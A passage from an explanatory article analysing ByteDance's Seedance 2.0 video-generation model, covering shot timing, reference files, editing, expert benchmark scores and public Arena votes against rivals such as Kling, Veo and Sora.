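| Combined shots, from an image | 3.47 | 3.20 | 3.53 | 2.93 |
| 15-second script, from an image | 3.40 | 3.07 | 3.87 | 3.00 |

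Seedance 2.0 leads in every row, but the samples look small. The decimals in the scores are consistent with averages over 14 clips for editing rhythm, 15 for each image-based row and only seven for each of the other two rows. With seven clips, the lead in motion on long scripts is two rating points in total. The lead on 15-second scripts is larger, at 13 points over 15 clips.

### Smooth cuts and obedient cuts

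On editing rhythm, Seedance 2.0 scores 4.21 for motion, more than a point higher than its score for following the prompt. The motion score covers how stable, plausible and lively the movement is, so it reflects the cutting only indirectly. Still, the gap means that raters often saw a convincing sequence that differed from the one the user had described.

That may be fine for someone looking for ideas, but it is less useful to a director with a finished storyboard, who may need a cut to fall on a line of dialogue or a beat of music. For 15-second scripts that start from an image, the order is reversed, and prompt following scores higher than motion. The image already shows the character, setting and lighting, which may leave less for the model to get wrong.

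*Seedance 1.5 pro* explains that when ByteDance's raters score prompt following, they put the user's intention above the literal wording unless the user asks for exact execution. A model can add details or refine the story without losing marks. If ByteDance kept this rule for version 2.0, a clip could score well even if its cuts came at the wrong times.

Outside tests suggest that this happens. Huang and colleagues used software to find the cuts in clips of 4 and 8 seconds and compared them with the requested times. Their score, before they convert it to a scale of 100, is

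$$\text{timing score} = e^{-E/T}$$

where $T$ is the length of the video and $E$ is the total timing error in seconds, with penalties for missing or extra shots. Kling 3.0 scored 82.4 and Seedance 2.0 scored 70.0. In an eight-second clip with a single cut, those scores would correspond to a cut about 0.8 seconds off for Kling and 1.4 seconds off for Seedance, if nothing else were wrong.

Seedance 2.0 used the requested type of transition (a hard cut, dissolve, fade or wipe) in 80.2% of the transitions it made, compared with 39.7% for Kling 3.0. Kling turned more than 90% of the requested gradual transitions into hard cuts. Seedance also kept faces more consistent from shot to shot, scoring 78.3 to Kling's 58.6. The two models scored almost the same on following camera instructions, at 58.1 and 57.8.

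*Beyond Coherence* (Zeng, Liao and colleagues, 2026) found a similar split using 295 prompts for 15-second videos. Kling was better at producing the right number of shots (0.956 against 0.865, where 1 is perfect) and the right shot lengths (0.911 against 0.739). Seedance was better at showing the requested events in the right shots (0.800 against 0.737). Alibaba led the study and makes the competing Wan models, but has no obvious reason to favour Kling over Seedance.

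A director therefore has reason to choose Kling if cuts must come at exact times, and Seedance if faces, events and gradual transitions matter more. An editor can partly correct Seedance's timing by trimming a shot that runs too long, but can't restore action that is missing because a shot ended too early.

Both models perform poorly when the order of events is more complicated. Seedance scored 0.576 on montage that follows one continuous chain of events, but 0.414, the same as Kling, on montage that breaks the chain, for example by switching between parallel stories.

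Neither model is good at carrying sound across a cut, as when viewers hear the next speaker before seeing them. Seedance scored 0.382 on sound at cuts and Kling scored 0.305. Generating sound and picture jointly may make this harder, because the network learns from clips in which the two match, while this technique requires them to separate briefly.

### Films longer than 15 seconds

A three-minute film needs at least twelve 15-second clips, or six of the 30-second clips that Seedance 2.5 can make. *CineDance* (2026) distinguishes between models that generate all shots in one pass and systems that generate them one at a time while carrying forward a memory of earlier shots. A filmmaker using Seedance 2.0 has to combine the two approaches. The model generates the shots within a clip together, but it starts each new clip from fresh noise, and only the prompt and any files the user supplies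 connect that clip to the last one.

In *MSBench*, VideoGen-of-Thought, a research system that generates its shots independently, scored 47.4 for keeping people and objects consistent and 41.6 for backgrounds. Seedance 2.0, working within single clips, scored 94.1 and 86.1. Huang and colleagues attribute VideoGen-of-Thought's poor consistency to generating shots separately, though this does not explain the whole gap because the systems differ in other ways too.

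If a second clip continues the sword fight, a portrait of the swordsman can preserve his face and robe, but if the portrait predates the fight, the robe will be clean again. The bamboo may grow in different places, the rain may be lighter, and the blademaster may be wearing the hat he lost. The user has to describe these details or supply a frame from the end of the first clip. That frame doesn't show what was behind the camera, so a reverse shot can still show a different forest.

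Seedance 2.0 can also continue an existing video, but ByteDance's raters found colour shifts and missing or duplicated characters in the results. Small changes can add up over a chain of clips until the last no longer resembles the first, even if each clip matches the one before it. *CineWeaver* (2026) tests for this drift with 15 sets of prompts, each for a video with more than 30 shots that lasts over a minute.

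Zeng and colleagues automated the assembly with a program that plans the shots, generates each one with some extra footage, joins them and repairs faulty parts in up to two further rounds. With Alibaba's Wan 2.7, the program raised the score for shot length from 0.556 to 0.913 and the score for sound at cuts from 0.231 to 0.619, but synchronization within shots fell from 0.436 to 0.277. Assembled videos also did worse on transitions that depend on matching positions across the cut, such as match cuts, because the shots on either side came from separate runs.

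Music is also a problem where clips join, because each clip has its own soundtrack and a melody may stop or change key every 15 seconds. One of ByteDance's launch prompts specifies no background music. A filmmaker can do the same for every clip, then add one piece of music to the finished sequence.

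## How reference images, videos and sounds control the result

The files that link one clip to the next are also the main way to control a single clip. In the prompt, the user states what the model should take from each. Because of the overall limit of twelve files, a user who fills all nine image slots has three left for video and sound. fal, a company that sells software developers access to AI models, sets these limits:

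| File type | Most files | Length and size | Formats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images | 9 | Up to 30 MB each | JPEG, PNG, WebP |
| Videos | 3 | 2 to 15 seconds and under 50 MB in total, at roughly 480p to 720p | MP4, MOV |
| Sound | 3 | Up to 15 seconds in total, 15 MB each | MP3, WAV |

Users who upload sound must also upload at least one image or video. Some resellers accept fewer files. Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, accepts at most four reference images and one reference video, according to its documentation page *Seedance 2.0*.

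ByteDance has not explained how the network uses these files. In a common design, encoders turn each file into tokens that stay free of noise while the network removes noise from the new clip. This lets the network use a photograph of a coat to work out the colour of a noisy patch of sleeve.

If Seedance 2.0 works this way, reference video requires by far the most computation of any input. At Seedance 1.0's compression ratios, nine 720p images would add about a tenth as many tokens as a new 15-second clip. Fifteen seconds of reference video would add as many tokens as the clip itself and, with full attention, quadruple the number of comparisons between tokens. This may be why the limits on reference video are so tight.

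### Tags and instructions

Each file has a tag, such as @Image1, @Video1 or @Audio1, which the user types into the prompt. Adobe's *Generate videos with Seedance* (2026), a help page for the company's Firefly software, gives the example "@Image1 is a person holding the object in @Image2."

A tag identifies a file but not which part of it to use. A video of a dancer contains her steps, her face, the room, the music and the camera movement, and the user may want only the steps. *Seedance 2.0 Basics*, a guide from Luma AI, which also offers the model, therefore recommends naming what to leave out as well as what to use, for example "Do not copy the subject or background from @Video1."

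Users also have to distinguish a reference image from a first frame. A first frame is the exact image the clip should open on. A reference image of a woman only shows what she looks like, and she may first appear ten seconds in, seen from behind. The *Seedance 2.0 Prompt Guide* from RunDiffusion, a company that hosts AI image and video tools, describes a separate mode for each. In the mode for mixed references, the user can still write that @image1 is the first frame. Cloudflare does not let users combine a first frame with reference images.

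Venice, another reseller, says in its guide *Seedance 2.0* that a single version of the model handles references, editing, extension and joining clips, and infers the task from the wording of the prompt. The same file can therefore produce very different results depending on whether the prompt is "Use @Video1 for the camera movement" or "extend @Video1".

### Four images for one short film

ByteDance Seed's prompt for a "healing" (gentle and comforting) film assigns a role to each of its four images but doesn't specify what the model should ignore. The table lists what each image must contribute and what the model must infer.

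| Image | What the model should take | What it may need to ignore | What it has to invent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Shooting script | Order of shots, shot sizes, camera movements, visuals and wording | Panel borders, drawing style and any sketched stand-in for the character | Movement within and between the panels |
| 2. Character | Face, hair and clothes | The pose and background | The voice, the walk and any side of the body not in the picture |
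| 3. Scene | Layout, materials and light | Any people in the picture | Whatever lies outside the picture |
| 4. Props | Shape, colour and markings | The background | Size in the character's hand, weight and sound |

The images can conflict. If the script shows a long-haired figure and the character picture shows a short-haired one, the model has to take her appearance from the character picture and only her position from the script. If the character stood in bright studio light and the room is dim, the model has to darken her face without making her look like someone else. The prompt includes no recording, so the model must generate all the music and background sound.

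BytePlus has since published more cautious advice for the successor model, Seedance 2.5, which accepts up to 50 files. In fal's *How To Use Seedance 2.5* (2026), BytePlus recommends storyboards of no more than 15 panels, in clean line art with little text. It advises users to state the reading order, describe each shot in the prompt and tell the model not to copy the drawing style. It also warns that a storyboard conveys the order of shots and their approximate compositions, and is not meant to be reproduced panel for panel.

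The launch prompt, by contrast, leaves the shot descriptions and even the wording to the image. ByteDance's demonstration shows that such a short prompt can work, but one selected clip doesn't show how often it does.

### The reference tests

ByteDance's April report, *Seedance 2.0*, scores reference-to-video generation on two main measures. Task following, scored from 1 to 3, measures whether the model did the kind of task the user requested. Reference alignment, scored from 1 to 5, measures how closely the result matches the supplied material. The report compares Seedance 2.0 with Kuaishou's Kling O1 and Kling 3 Omni (the version of Kling 3.0 that accepts references) and with Vidu Q2 Pro, from the Chinese company ShengShu Technology. A few tests also included Google's Veo 3.1, OpenAI's Sora 2 or Alibaba's Wan 2.6.

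Seedance 2.0 scored highest overall on both measures, with 2.50 for task following against 2.32 for Kling 3.0, and 3.03 for reference alignment against 2.37. The detailed results are less even:

| Task | Task following (1–3): Seedance 2.0 | Best rival | Reference alignment (1–5): Seedance 2.0 | Best rival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subject from an image | 2.80 | 2.71 (Kling O1) | 3.18 | 2.71 (Kling O1) |
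| Subject from a video | 2.95 | 2.67 (Kling 3 Omni) | 3.35 | 2.50 (Kling 3 Omni) |
| Subject from image and sound | 2.29 | 2.11 (Kling 3 Omni) | 2.37 | 2.05 (Kling 3 Omni) |
| Motion | 2.60 | 2.20 (Kling 3 Omni) | 2.64 | 1.97 (Kling 3 Omni) |
| Style | 2.57 | 2.15 (Vidu Q2 Pro) | 2.37 | 1.85 (Vidu Q2 Pro) |
| Editing | 2.20 | 2.29 (Kling O1) | 3.79 | 3.03 (Kling O1) |
| Continuation | 2.88 | none tested | 3.18 | none tested |
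| Extension | 1.93 | 2.78 (Veo 3.1) | 3.28 | 3.44 (Veo 3.1) |

Seedance 2.0 leads in average alignment for motion, style, and combined image and sound, but it scores below 3 out of 5 in all three. Elsewhere in its tests, ByteDance counts a clip as usable only if it scores at least 3. These results don't support ByteDance's claim on its product page, *Seedance 2.0*, that the model gives users "full control over performance, lighting, shadow, and camera movement."

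ByteDance also counted how many of 22 task types each model supports. Seedance 2.0 supports 20, compared with 13 for Vidu Q2 Pro, 10 for Kling O1 and 9 for Kling 3 Omni. None of the models supports the two that Seedance 2.0 lacks, which are editing a video's sound and combining an audio-visual subject reference with a separate recording.

These totals depend on how ByteDance drew up the list. For example, it counts continuation with and without an extra subject image as two tasks, and does the same for extension. All of Seedance's lead over Vidu comes from seven entries, three for visual effects and four for continuation and extension. On the remaining 15, both models support 13. The totals also don't measure quality. Vidu supports motion reference, but its alignment score for that task is 1.14, barely above the minimum.

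### Subjects and voices

A subject reference shows a person, animal or object that the user wants in a new scene, though many products reject uploads that show real people's faces. The model should keep the subject's appearance and invent its movements, expressions and unseen sides. Seedance does this well when the source is an image. Every clip scored at least 2 out of 3 for task following, and 80% scored 3.

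A video gives the model more information because it shows the subject from several angles and in motion. With video, 95% of the clips got full marks for task following, and the alignment score rose from 3.18 to 3.35. In one subject-reference test, which ByteDance labels "first video" without defining the term, Seedance scored 2.89 for task following, behind Sora 2 at 3.00 and Kling 3 Omni at 2.91. Seedance and Sora 2 tied on alignment at 3.27.

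ByteDance acknowledged at the launch that several subjects are harder for the model than one. With four portraits, it has to distinguish four faces and match each to the right name, clothes and lines. BytePlus advises users of Seedance 2.5 to assign each portrait in its own sentence, since "images 1 through 4 define four characters" doesn't specify which image shows which character. The model may also treat several views of one object as separate objects, so someone who uploads four views of a desk lamp should state that they show the same lamp.

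Adding a voice makes the task much harder. When the user supplies a picture of a character and a voice recording, the model has to preserve both the face and the voice. If the character says new words, the model also has to work out how that voice would pronounce them and match the lip movements to the speech. Seedance scored only 2.29 out of 3 for following this kind of request and 2.37 out of 5 for alignment. Kling 3 Omni, the only other model ByteDance tested on this task, scored lower on both.

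A recording can also serve as background music or set the rhythm of the cuts. ByteDance praises the model's beat-matching in general terms but has published no separate score for either use, so the claim is hard to check for music the user supplies.

### Motion, effects and style

With motion reference, the user uploads a video of a movement and asks for a different subject to perform it. The model should copy the steps, their timing and sometimes the camera's path, but not the person or place. It also has to generate how the movement looks on a new body. If the original dancer wore trousers and the new one wears a long skirt, the model has to generate the skirt's swing without an example in the source video.

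A model can fail by copying too little of a movement, either simplifying it or leaving part of it out. ByteDance's raters often saw rival models miss parts of full-body movements, and Seedance's alignment score of 2.64 suggests that it frequently departs from the source too.

The model can also copy too much from a reference. *ORAV* (2026), a benchmark for generating video and sound from mixed inputs, includes a task that transfers a foxtrot from a competition video to two new dancers in an empty ballroom. Kling 3 Omni's clip had an unwanted dancer in the foreground for about three seconds, and Alibaba's Wan 3.0 kept the competition crowd. Seedance 2.5 showed only the requested couple and a bare room. This is one example from the successor model, so it is weak evidence about version 2.0.

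If a reference video already shows a movement clearly, BytePlus advises users of Seedance 2.5 not to describe every step again in the prompt, because the description may conflict with the video. For example, the prompt might say "she turns left" when the dancer in the video turns right.

A visual-effect reference works similarly, but the model has to copy a transformation. If a coat in the source bursts into petals, the user might want a suitcase to do the same. The model should keep the effect's pace and look but invent how a suitcase would come apart. ByteDance lists Seedance as the only model in its main comparison that supports this, but has not published a separate score for it.

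A style reference can be a still image or a video. The model should copy its brushwork, colours and texture, but not the objects in it. From a painting of a mountain village, for example, it should take the way the roofs are painted but not the roofs themselves. Seedance got full marks for task following in 60% of clips, compared with 33% for Vidu Q2 Pro and 11% for Kling O1, but its alignment score of 2.37 is much less impressive. ByteDance found that rivals often failed when a request combined a style with a subject, because they treated the request as an instruction to edit the reference image.

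### Why the first frame changes

Suppose a user supplies a picture of a skater standing at the barrier as the first frame, and a motion video that opens with another skater already gliding in profile. The start of the clip can't match both. If it opens exactly like the picture, the skater has to turn, push off and gain speed before she can copy the video, and by then part of the routine has passed. If it follows the video from the start, her pose and position won't match the picture.

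Kling 3 Omni scored 4.31 out of 5 for preserving the first frame in these tasks, compared with 2.71 for Seedance. According to ByteDance, Kling tends to keep the first frame almost unchanged but then produces weaker movement than Seedance.

A likely reason is that the picture influences more than the opening frame. The next few frames should look much like the picture, so a network that relies on it heavily will make only small changes. A network that gives more weight to the motion video will move the limbs and camera sooner, and because the model generates the whole clip together, that movement can also alter the opening frame.

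Still, a model can improve at both following motion and preserving the first frame. Kling 3 Omni beat the older Kling O1 on first-frame preservation (4.31 against 3.46) and motion alignment (1.97 against 1.68). Vidu Q2 Pro did worse than Seedance on both. Seedance also doesn't seem to handle starting images badly in general. In ordinary image-to-video generation, with no motion video to follow, it scored 3.31 for image preservation, against 3.18 for Kling 3.0.

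Kling is therefore the safer choice for an advertisement that has to open on an exact picture of a product and copy a filmed movement. A Seedance user could instead describe the movement in words, or show the original picture first and then cut to the generated clip.

### Editing an existing clip

In editing, the uploaded video provides almost everything in the result, and the user specifies what to change. One of BytePlus's examples for Seedance 2.5 replaces a yellow folding desk lamp with a white one from a photograph. The desk, books, hands and camera movement should stay the same. The model has to generate any views of the new lamp that the photograph doesn't show, and hide the lamp behind a hand whenever the old one was hidden.

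Changing an action affects more of the clip. In RunDiffusion's sample prompt, a man's expression turns cold and he pushes a woman into the water, while the setting and camera angle stay the same. From the push onward, the model can no longer follow the woman's original movements and has to generate her fall, the splash and the water behind where she stood.

Seedance scored 2.20 out of 3 for following editing requests, slightly below Kling O1 at 2.29 and Kling 3 Omni at 2.24. ByteDance found that every model sometimes failed to make the requested change and sometimes changed other parts of the picture too. Seedance did much better at matching the reference material. It also led on editing consistency, which measures how well a model preserves the rest of the video, with 3.75 out of 5 compared with 3.09 for Kling 3 Omni.

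ByteDance's overall table shows a much smaller lead for Seedance in editing consistency, 3.54 against 3.37. The company does not explain why the lead is smaller, but for all four models the overall score is close to a weighted average in which first-frame preservation counts for about a fifth. If ByteDance calculated it this way, the overall score understates Seedance's advantage in editing itself, because Kling's strong first-frame score narrows the gap.

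BytePlus warns users of Seedance 2.5 that an edited video can differ in length from the original by about 0.3 seconds, or seven frames at 24 frames per second. The two versions may therefore not line up exactly, which could matter to an editor who wants to cut between them or keep the original soundtrack.

### Continuing and extending a video

ByteDance scores continuation and extension separately, although both add new material to an existing video. Continuation carries on the plot and appears to allow a new shot, while extension has to join the source seamlessly, after its last frame or before its first.

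In ByteDance's launch example, the prompt is to extend a video of a man in orange on a brown horse. In the extension, he gallops to a tree, breaks off two blossoms, dismounts and gives the flowers to a woman on a white horse. The man, his horse and the visual style have to match the original video. The model generates the visual details that the prompt leaves open, including the other riders who enter the frame.

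Seedance scored 2.88 out of 3 for task following in continuation. ByteDance found that it handled long and complex plots well, apart from colour shifts and missing or duplicated characters. No other model in the comparison offered continuation.

Extending a video is Seedance's weakest reference task. It scored 1.93 for task following, while Veo 3.1 scored 2.78. Only 32% of Seedance's clips got full marks, compared with 89% of Veo's. If raters gave only whole numbers, these figures imply that about 39% of Seedance's extensions got the lowest mark, against 11% of Veo's. The alignment scores were much closer, at 3.28 for Seedance and 3.44 for Veo, so Seedance's new footage often resembled the source even when it failed as an extension.

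The comparison somewhat favours Veo, because Veo can extend only videos it generated, while Seedance accepts any suitable upload, including filmed footage with camera shake, grain or lighting that may be hard for the model to reproduce. But the gap is too large to dismiss, and Seedance's much higher score for continuation suggests that the seamless join is the main difficulty. A cut to a new angle hides small differences in position or colour, but in an unbroken shot it is easy to notice a horse that slows down abruptly or shifts by a few pixels.

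Extending a video backwards adds another problem, since the new footage has to end exactly where the source begins. BytePlus advises users of Seedance 2.5 to describe the final moment of the new footage in detail, including poses, props, light and camera position. If they write only that the new part should connect to the source, characters from later in the story may appear too early.

### Borrowed choreography

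The reference functions make demonstration clips harder to judge. The Decoder reported at the release that Seedance 2.0 can take movements, camera work and effects from an uploaded video and replace the characters. A user could film two friends rehearsing a fight in a car park and ask the model to turn them into knights on a bridge. Viewers might then think the model can choreograph a fight, although the friends worked out every blow.

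Copying motion from a reference video can also make the model look better at simulating physics than it is. Real people shift their weight before they kick and stagger when they land badly, and a faithful copy keeps those details. The model would still have to generate the armour, the bridge and the clang of the swords, and fit the movements to new bodies, which the alignment scores show is difficult, but those skills are different from inventing a believable fight.

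A viewer needs the uploaded files as well as the prompt to tell the two apart. This applies to any widely shared fight scene, including the clip with the likenesses of Tom Cruise and Brad Pitt. A stray person or background from the source can reveal a borrowed video, as in Kling's foxtrot, but the absence of such traces doesn't rule one out.

ByteDance labelled its launch examples by type of input. It presented the skating routine and the sword fight as text-to-video, so no uploaded footage supplied their movements. The company's ratings also suggest that Seedance can produce convincing motion without reference footage. The model averaged 3.75 out of 5 for motion from text alone and 3.24 in the reference tests, although the tasks were different.

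## How the model scored in expert ratings and public votes

ByteDance's ratings for shots and reference files come from SeedVideoBench 2.0, which also covers ordinary text-to-video and image-to-video generation. The company built the benchmark with media industry experts, and Seedance 2.0 came first overall in both tasks. But ByteDance chose the prompts, the rivals and the raters, so blind public votes and tests by outside researchers are an important check.

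### How ByteDance rated the clips

The April report, *Seedance 2.0*, describes an evaluation with two tracks. Software measures qualities that ByteDance considers objective, such as the stability of motion. Experts judge subjective qualities, such as aesthetics, without knowing which model made each clip. The report does not explain how the two kinds of result combine into a single score for motion, and it omits the number of raters and how often they agreed.

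For text-to-video, each model has six average scores on a scale from 1 to 5. Three are for the picture (motion, prompt following, and aesthetics) and three are for the sound (quality, synchronization with the picture, and prompt following). ByteDance calls a clip usable if it scores at least 3 and satisfactory if it scores at least 4. It calls the share of clips that score 5 the "delight rate".

ByteDance has not published the number of clips, but its percentages fit about 326 per model for the picture and 224 for the sound. For example, the 97.55% usability rate for motion equals 318 out of 326. The category averages fit 30 groups of 7 to 14 picture clips and 17 groups of 7 to 34 sound clips. These groups add up to exactly 326 and 224, so the inferred totals are fairly secure.

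Sora 2 Pro and Veo 3.1 seem to have had fewer clips, about 315 and 289 for the picture. Their services may have refused some prompts or failed to finish them. If so, ByteDance left those prompts out of the averages instead of counting them as failures, which would raise the two models' scores.

### Text-to-video scores

| Measure (1–5) | Seedance 2.0 | Kling 3.0 | Sora 2 Pro | Veo 3.1 | Seedance 1.5 pro |
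|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Motion | 3.75 | 3.10 | 2.69 | 2.73 | 2.39 |
| Picture follows prompt | 3.43 | 2.78 | 2.81 | 2.59 | 2.59 |
| Aesthetics | 3.67 | 3.36 | 2.82 | 2.88 | 3.19 |
| Sound quality | 3.63 | 2.74 | 2.76 | 2.62 | 2.88 |
| Synchronization | 3.75 | 2.78 | 2.65 | 2.54 | 2.91 |
| Sound follows prompt | 3.56 | 2.54 | 2.92 | 2.24 | 2.69 |

Seedance 2.0 scores 0.65 points higher on motion than the runner-up, Kling 3.0. With about 326 clips per model, the margin of error on that gap is about 0.1, so chance can't explain it, though bias in the choice of prompts or in the ratings could.

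Seedance's motion was usable in 97.55% of clips and satisfactory in 67.18%, compared with 82.82% and 28.22% for Kling 3.0. Seedance's lead was larger for satisfactory motion than for usable motion. Top marks were rare even for Seedance, which received them for 10.43% of its clips.

Seedance 2.0 had more trouble following the prompt. On this measure, its picture was usable in 84.97% of clips and satisfactory in 51.23%. Its lettering improved greatly. The score for creative text, such as words formed from objects or special effects, rose from 1.86 in version 1.5 pro to 3.43.

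Someone who needs a clip usually needs it to pass on every measure, but ByteDance has not published the share of clips that did. The separate failure rates imply that between 79% and 85% of Seedance's clips were usable on all three picture measures, depending on how often the same clip failed on more than one. For Kling 3.0, the share was at most 59%.

The gap is even wider in sound quality, where experts rated the sound satisfactory in 62.05% of Seedance's clips and in less than 10% of any other model's. The choice of prompts may have contributed, because about 51 of the 224 sound clips tested Chinese speech or opera and only about 12 tested English. But Seedance also led clearly in English, scoring 4.17 for sound quality against 3.17 for Kling 3.0, the next best model. The English sample is small, but it shows no sign that the lead depends on Chinese.

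### Scores with a starting image

For image-to-video, ByteDance replaced aesthetics with image preservation, which measures how faithfully the clip keeps the supplied picture's content. The percentages are consistent with about 278 picture clips and 233 sound clips for Seedance 2.0.

The model again came first on all six measures, but its visual scores were lower than in text-to-video, except for prompt following, which rose slightly. It scored 3.35 for motion, against 2.80 for Kling 3.0, and 3.46 for prompt following, against 2.87 for Veo 3.1. In image preservation, it led Kling by only 0.13 points, and the two models had almost the same share of usable clips (91.37% and 90.55%).

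The rate of satisfactory motion was 43.88% with a starting image, compared with 67.18% with text alone. The prompts were different, so the image may not be the cause. But an image does restrict the model, which has to generate believable movement from a given pose and camera position.

On sound, Seedance 2.0 scored 3.61 for quality, 3.54 for synchronization and 3.70 for following the prompt. The closest competitor, ByteDance's own Seedance 1.5 pro, scored 3.07, 2.95 and 3.10.

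Kling 2.6 scored 0.56 for following prompts about animal sounds, although the stated scale starts at 1. ByteDance doesn't explain the score. Raters may have given zero when the requested sound was missing, or the number may be a mistake.

### Categories it lost or tied

In text-to-video motion, Seedance 2.0 led in 29 of 30 categories and tied with Kling 3.0 in the other, coordinated movement by groups. The other measures had more exceptions:

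| Text-to-video measure | Lost | Tied |
|---|---|---|
| Picture follows prompt | Abstract prompts and framing (to Sora 2 Pro), human-like movement by animals or objects (to Veo 3.1) | Surreal motion |
| Aesthetics | Surreal motion (to Kling 3.0), consumer visual effects (to Seedance 1.5 pro) | Holidays, advanced camera movement, combined shots, fine hand motion, human-like movement |
| Sound quality | None | None |
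| Synchronization | None | Off-screen voices |
| Sound follows prompt | None | Off-screen voices |

Many of these differences, including Seedance's narrow wins, are too small to mean much. Veo's 3.00 to 2.86 lead in human-like movement, for example, amounts to a single rating point in total if the category had seven clips, as the averages suggest.

Seedance had the best sound quality for Chinese dialects and accents, but its average score of 2.82 was below ByteDance's own threshold for a usable clip. The developers single out dialects as an area of marked improvement. The score for following dialect and accent prompts did rise, but only from 1.82 for version 1.5 pro to 2.91.

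When given a starting image, Seedance 1.5 pro followed sound prompts better than Seedance 2.0 in Japanese (3.63 to 3.13), Korean (3.50 to 3.38) and Portuguese (4.00 to 3.63). Veo 3.1 followed the prompt better than Seedance 2.0 in casual portraits and other everyday creative clips, as did Kling 2.6 in difficult camera shots. Kling 3.0 preserved the starting image better in scenes of natural phenomena.

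Every model was weak at everyday physical reactions, such as what happens to an object when someone pushes it. Seedance's motion score of 2.87 in these image-to-video clips was enough for first place.

ByteDance lists deformations, sound distortion, lip-sync errors, shimmering or grainy fine detail, and trouble with complex edits among the model's remaining faults, but doesn't say how common each one is. Only about eight of the 326 text-to-video clips scored below 3 for motion, so either serious motion errors were rare or the raters were lenient.

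### Blind votes on Arena

Arena, formerly LMArena, is a website created by researchers from the University of California, Berkeley, where the public compares AI models. For video, a user sees clips from two unnamed models side by side and votes for the better one. Nobody scores motion or sound separately. The site turns the votes into an Elo-style score, a type of rating that comes from chess. Only the difference between two scores has a meaning. If one model is $D$ points ahead of another, the expected share of votes it wins against that model is

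$$P = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{-D/400}}$$

On 6 March 2026, a Google model led the text-to-video table with 1381 points, according to Arena (2026), and ByteDance had no model in the top twelve. By 8 April, Seedance 2.0 was first with 1450 points, 79 ahead of Google's Veo 3.1. It also led in image-to-video with 1449 points, 29 ahead of Grok Imagine Video, from Elon Musk's company xAI. Putting these leads into the formula gives

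$$P_{79} = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{-0.1975}} \approx 0.61 \qquad P_{29} = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{-0.0725}} \approx 0.54$$

Based on Arena's scores, users would prefer Seedance to Veo in about 61 of 100 text-to-video comparisons, and to Grok in about 54 of 100 image-to-video comparisons. Arena still labelled Seedance's scores preliminary, with 2,702 votes for text-to-video and 6,998 for image-to-video. Given the stated margins of error for Seedance and Veo, Seedance's true text-to-video win rate against Veo would be between roughly 58% and 64%.

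Arena gives each model a "rank spread", the range of positions it could hold given the uncertainty in the votes. Seedance's spread included only first place, which means its lead was statistically clear. ByteDance also cites the spread as evidence of top performance "across evaluation dimensions", but it doesn't support that claim because each vote records only a single overall preference.

The developers also note that Seedance won at 720p against rivals at 1080p, and conclude that viewers care more about motion and coherence than resolution. The scores for Google's Veo 3.1 lend this some support, since the version labelled 1080p scored 1371 and the version without that label scored 1369.

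Seedance's lead soon shrank because a new competitor from Alibaba arrived. On 12 May, ByteDance scored 1457 on Arena after 22,185 votes, and Alibaba scored 1435. That 22-point lead means an expected win rate of 53%. Google's best model was still 85 points behind ByteDance, about as far as in April.

Alibaba's HappyHorse-1.0 appeared on the leaderboards in early April. *ByteDance Bids for Video Leadership* reports that it led Seedance that spring in three of four categories on a second blind-voting site, run by Artificial Analysis. Seedance led in the fourth, image-to-video with sound. In a later ranking, Artificial Analysis' *Text to Video Leaderboard (With Audio)*, the two models tied at 1211 points, ahead of Veo 3.1 at 1094 and Kling 3.0 at 1093.

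### Why the experts' gap looks wider

A lead of 0.65 on a five-point scale and a win rate of 61% measure different things, so the lead may not be as much larger as it sounds. ByteDance's usability, satisfaction and delight rates allow a fairer comparison. They show how often a randomly drawn Seedance clip would get a higher expert score than a randomly drawn rival clip, with a tie counted as half a win. The rates don't separate scores of 1 and 2, so the calculation treats those as equal. The table shows the results beside the win rates from public votes.

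| Seedance 2.0 against | Motion | Picture follows prompt | Aesthetics | Sound quality | Public votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kling 3.0 | 73% | 69% | 61% | 80% | 66% (Artificial Analysis) |
| Veo 3.1 | 85% | 75% | 78% | 84% | 61% (Arena), 66% (Artificial Analysis) |

In the comparison between Seedance 2.0 and Kling 3.0, the public votes fall within the range of the experts' picture ratings. The two models' scores on individual clips overlap a great deal. Even on motion, a random Kling clip would score at least as high as a random Seedance clip about 44% of the time.

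The expert ratings and public votes differ mainly on Veo, which did much worse with ByteDance's experts than with the public. The prompts are a likely reason. ByteDance tested many things that Veo does badly, including creative lettering, where Veo scored 1.67 for following the prompt, and Chinese dialects, where it scored 1.20. Arena's users may rarely ask for either.

ByteDance's test is also partly tied to the model's development. In a related study, evaluators tried to tell Seedance clips from real footage, and the developers used the findings to adjust the look of the model's videos. A model tuned to satisfy one group of evaluators may appeal less to the general public.

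But outside experts have also found a wide gap. In *WorldReasonBench*, Wu, Cui and colleagues (2026) had 15 trained annotators rate clips from Seedance and its rivals for reasoning, consistency over time and aesthetics. The researchers turned the ratings into about 6,000 pairwise preferences and calculated Elo scores from them. Seedance scored 1471 and Veo 3.1 Fast scored 1253, a lead of 218 points that implies a win rate of about 78%, excluding ties.

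Part of this gap may come from the difference in rating methods. Combining several people's ratings evens out differences in taste, so a small advantage that most raters notice can decide a comparison. On Arena, one person's preference for a certain colour or face can decide a vote. The annotators also gave reasoning the most weight, while casual voters may care more about how a video looks.

### Predicting what happens next

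*WorldReasonBench* tests whether a video model can work out the consequences of a situation. Each of its 436 cases starts with an image and a short instruction that doesn't describe the outcome. In one case, a person quickly pulls away a tablecloth, and in another, a calendar has to show the correct date after today passes.

Wu and colleagues prepared five to seven questions per case, with correct answers. One AI model watched the video and answered the questions, and another marked the answers. The main score combines accuracy on all questions, $A$, with accuracy on those about the order of events and their causes, $s$:

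$$\text{score} = A^{0.8} \times s^{0.2}$$

This lowers the score of a video that ends with the right objects in view but reaches that state in an impossible way. Seedance had an $A$ of 41.2% and an $s$ of about 35%, which gives a score of 39.8. This was the highest of the models tested, ahead of Veo 3.1 Fast at 35.3 and Kling at 32.7. When the researchers repeatedly resampled the cases to test the ranking, Seedance came first 89.3% of the time.

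Seedance 2.0, the leading model, failed most of the questions. It scored highest on information, which includes reading data and preserving text, at 47.6. It also led in logic, but with only 31.7. Veo scored higher on general world knowledge (55.0 to 43.2), as did Sora 2 on human behaviour (44.7 to 35.9).

The study also shows that AI can be unreliable at choosing between videos. When an AI judge compared clips in pairs, it ranked two versions of Sora 2 above Seedance, while the human annotators put Seedance well ahead. The judge received only eight frames per video, too few to assess how smoothly things moved. The question-based scores matched the human ranking much better.

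### Matching each sound to its source

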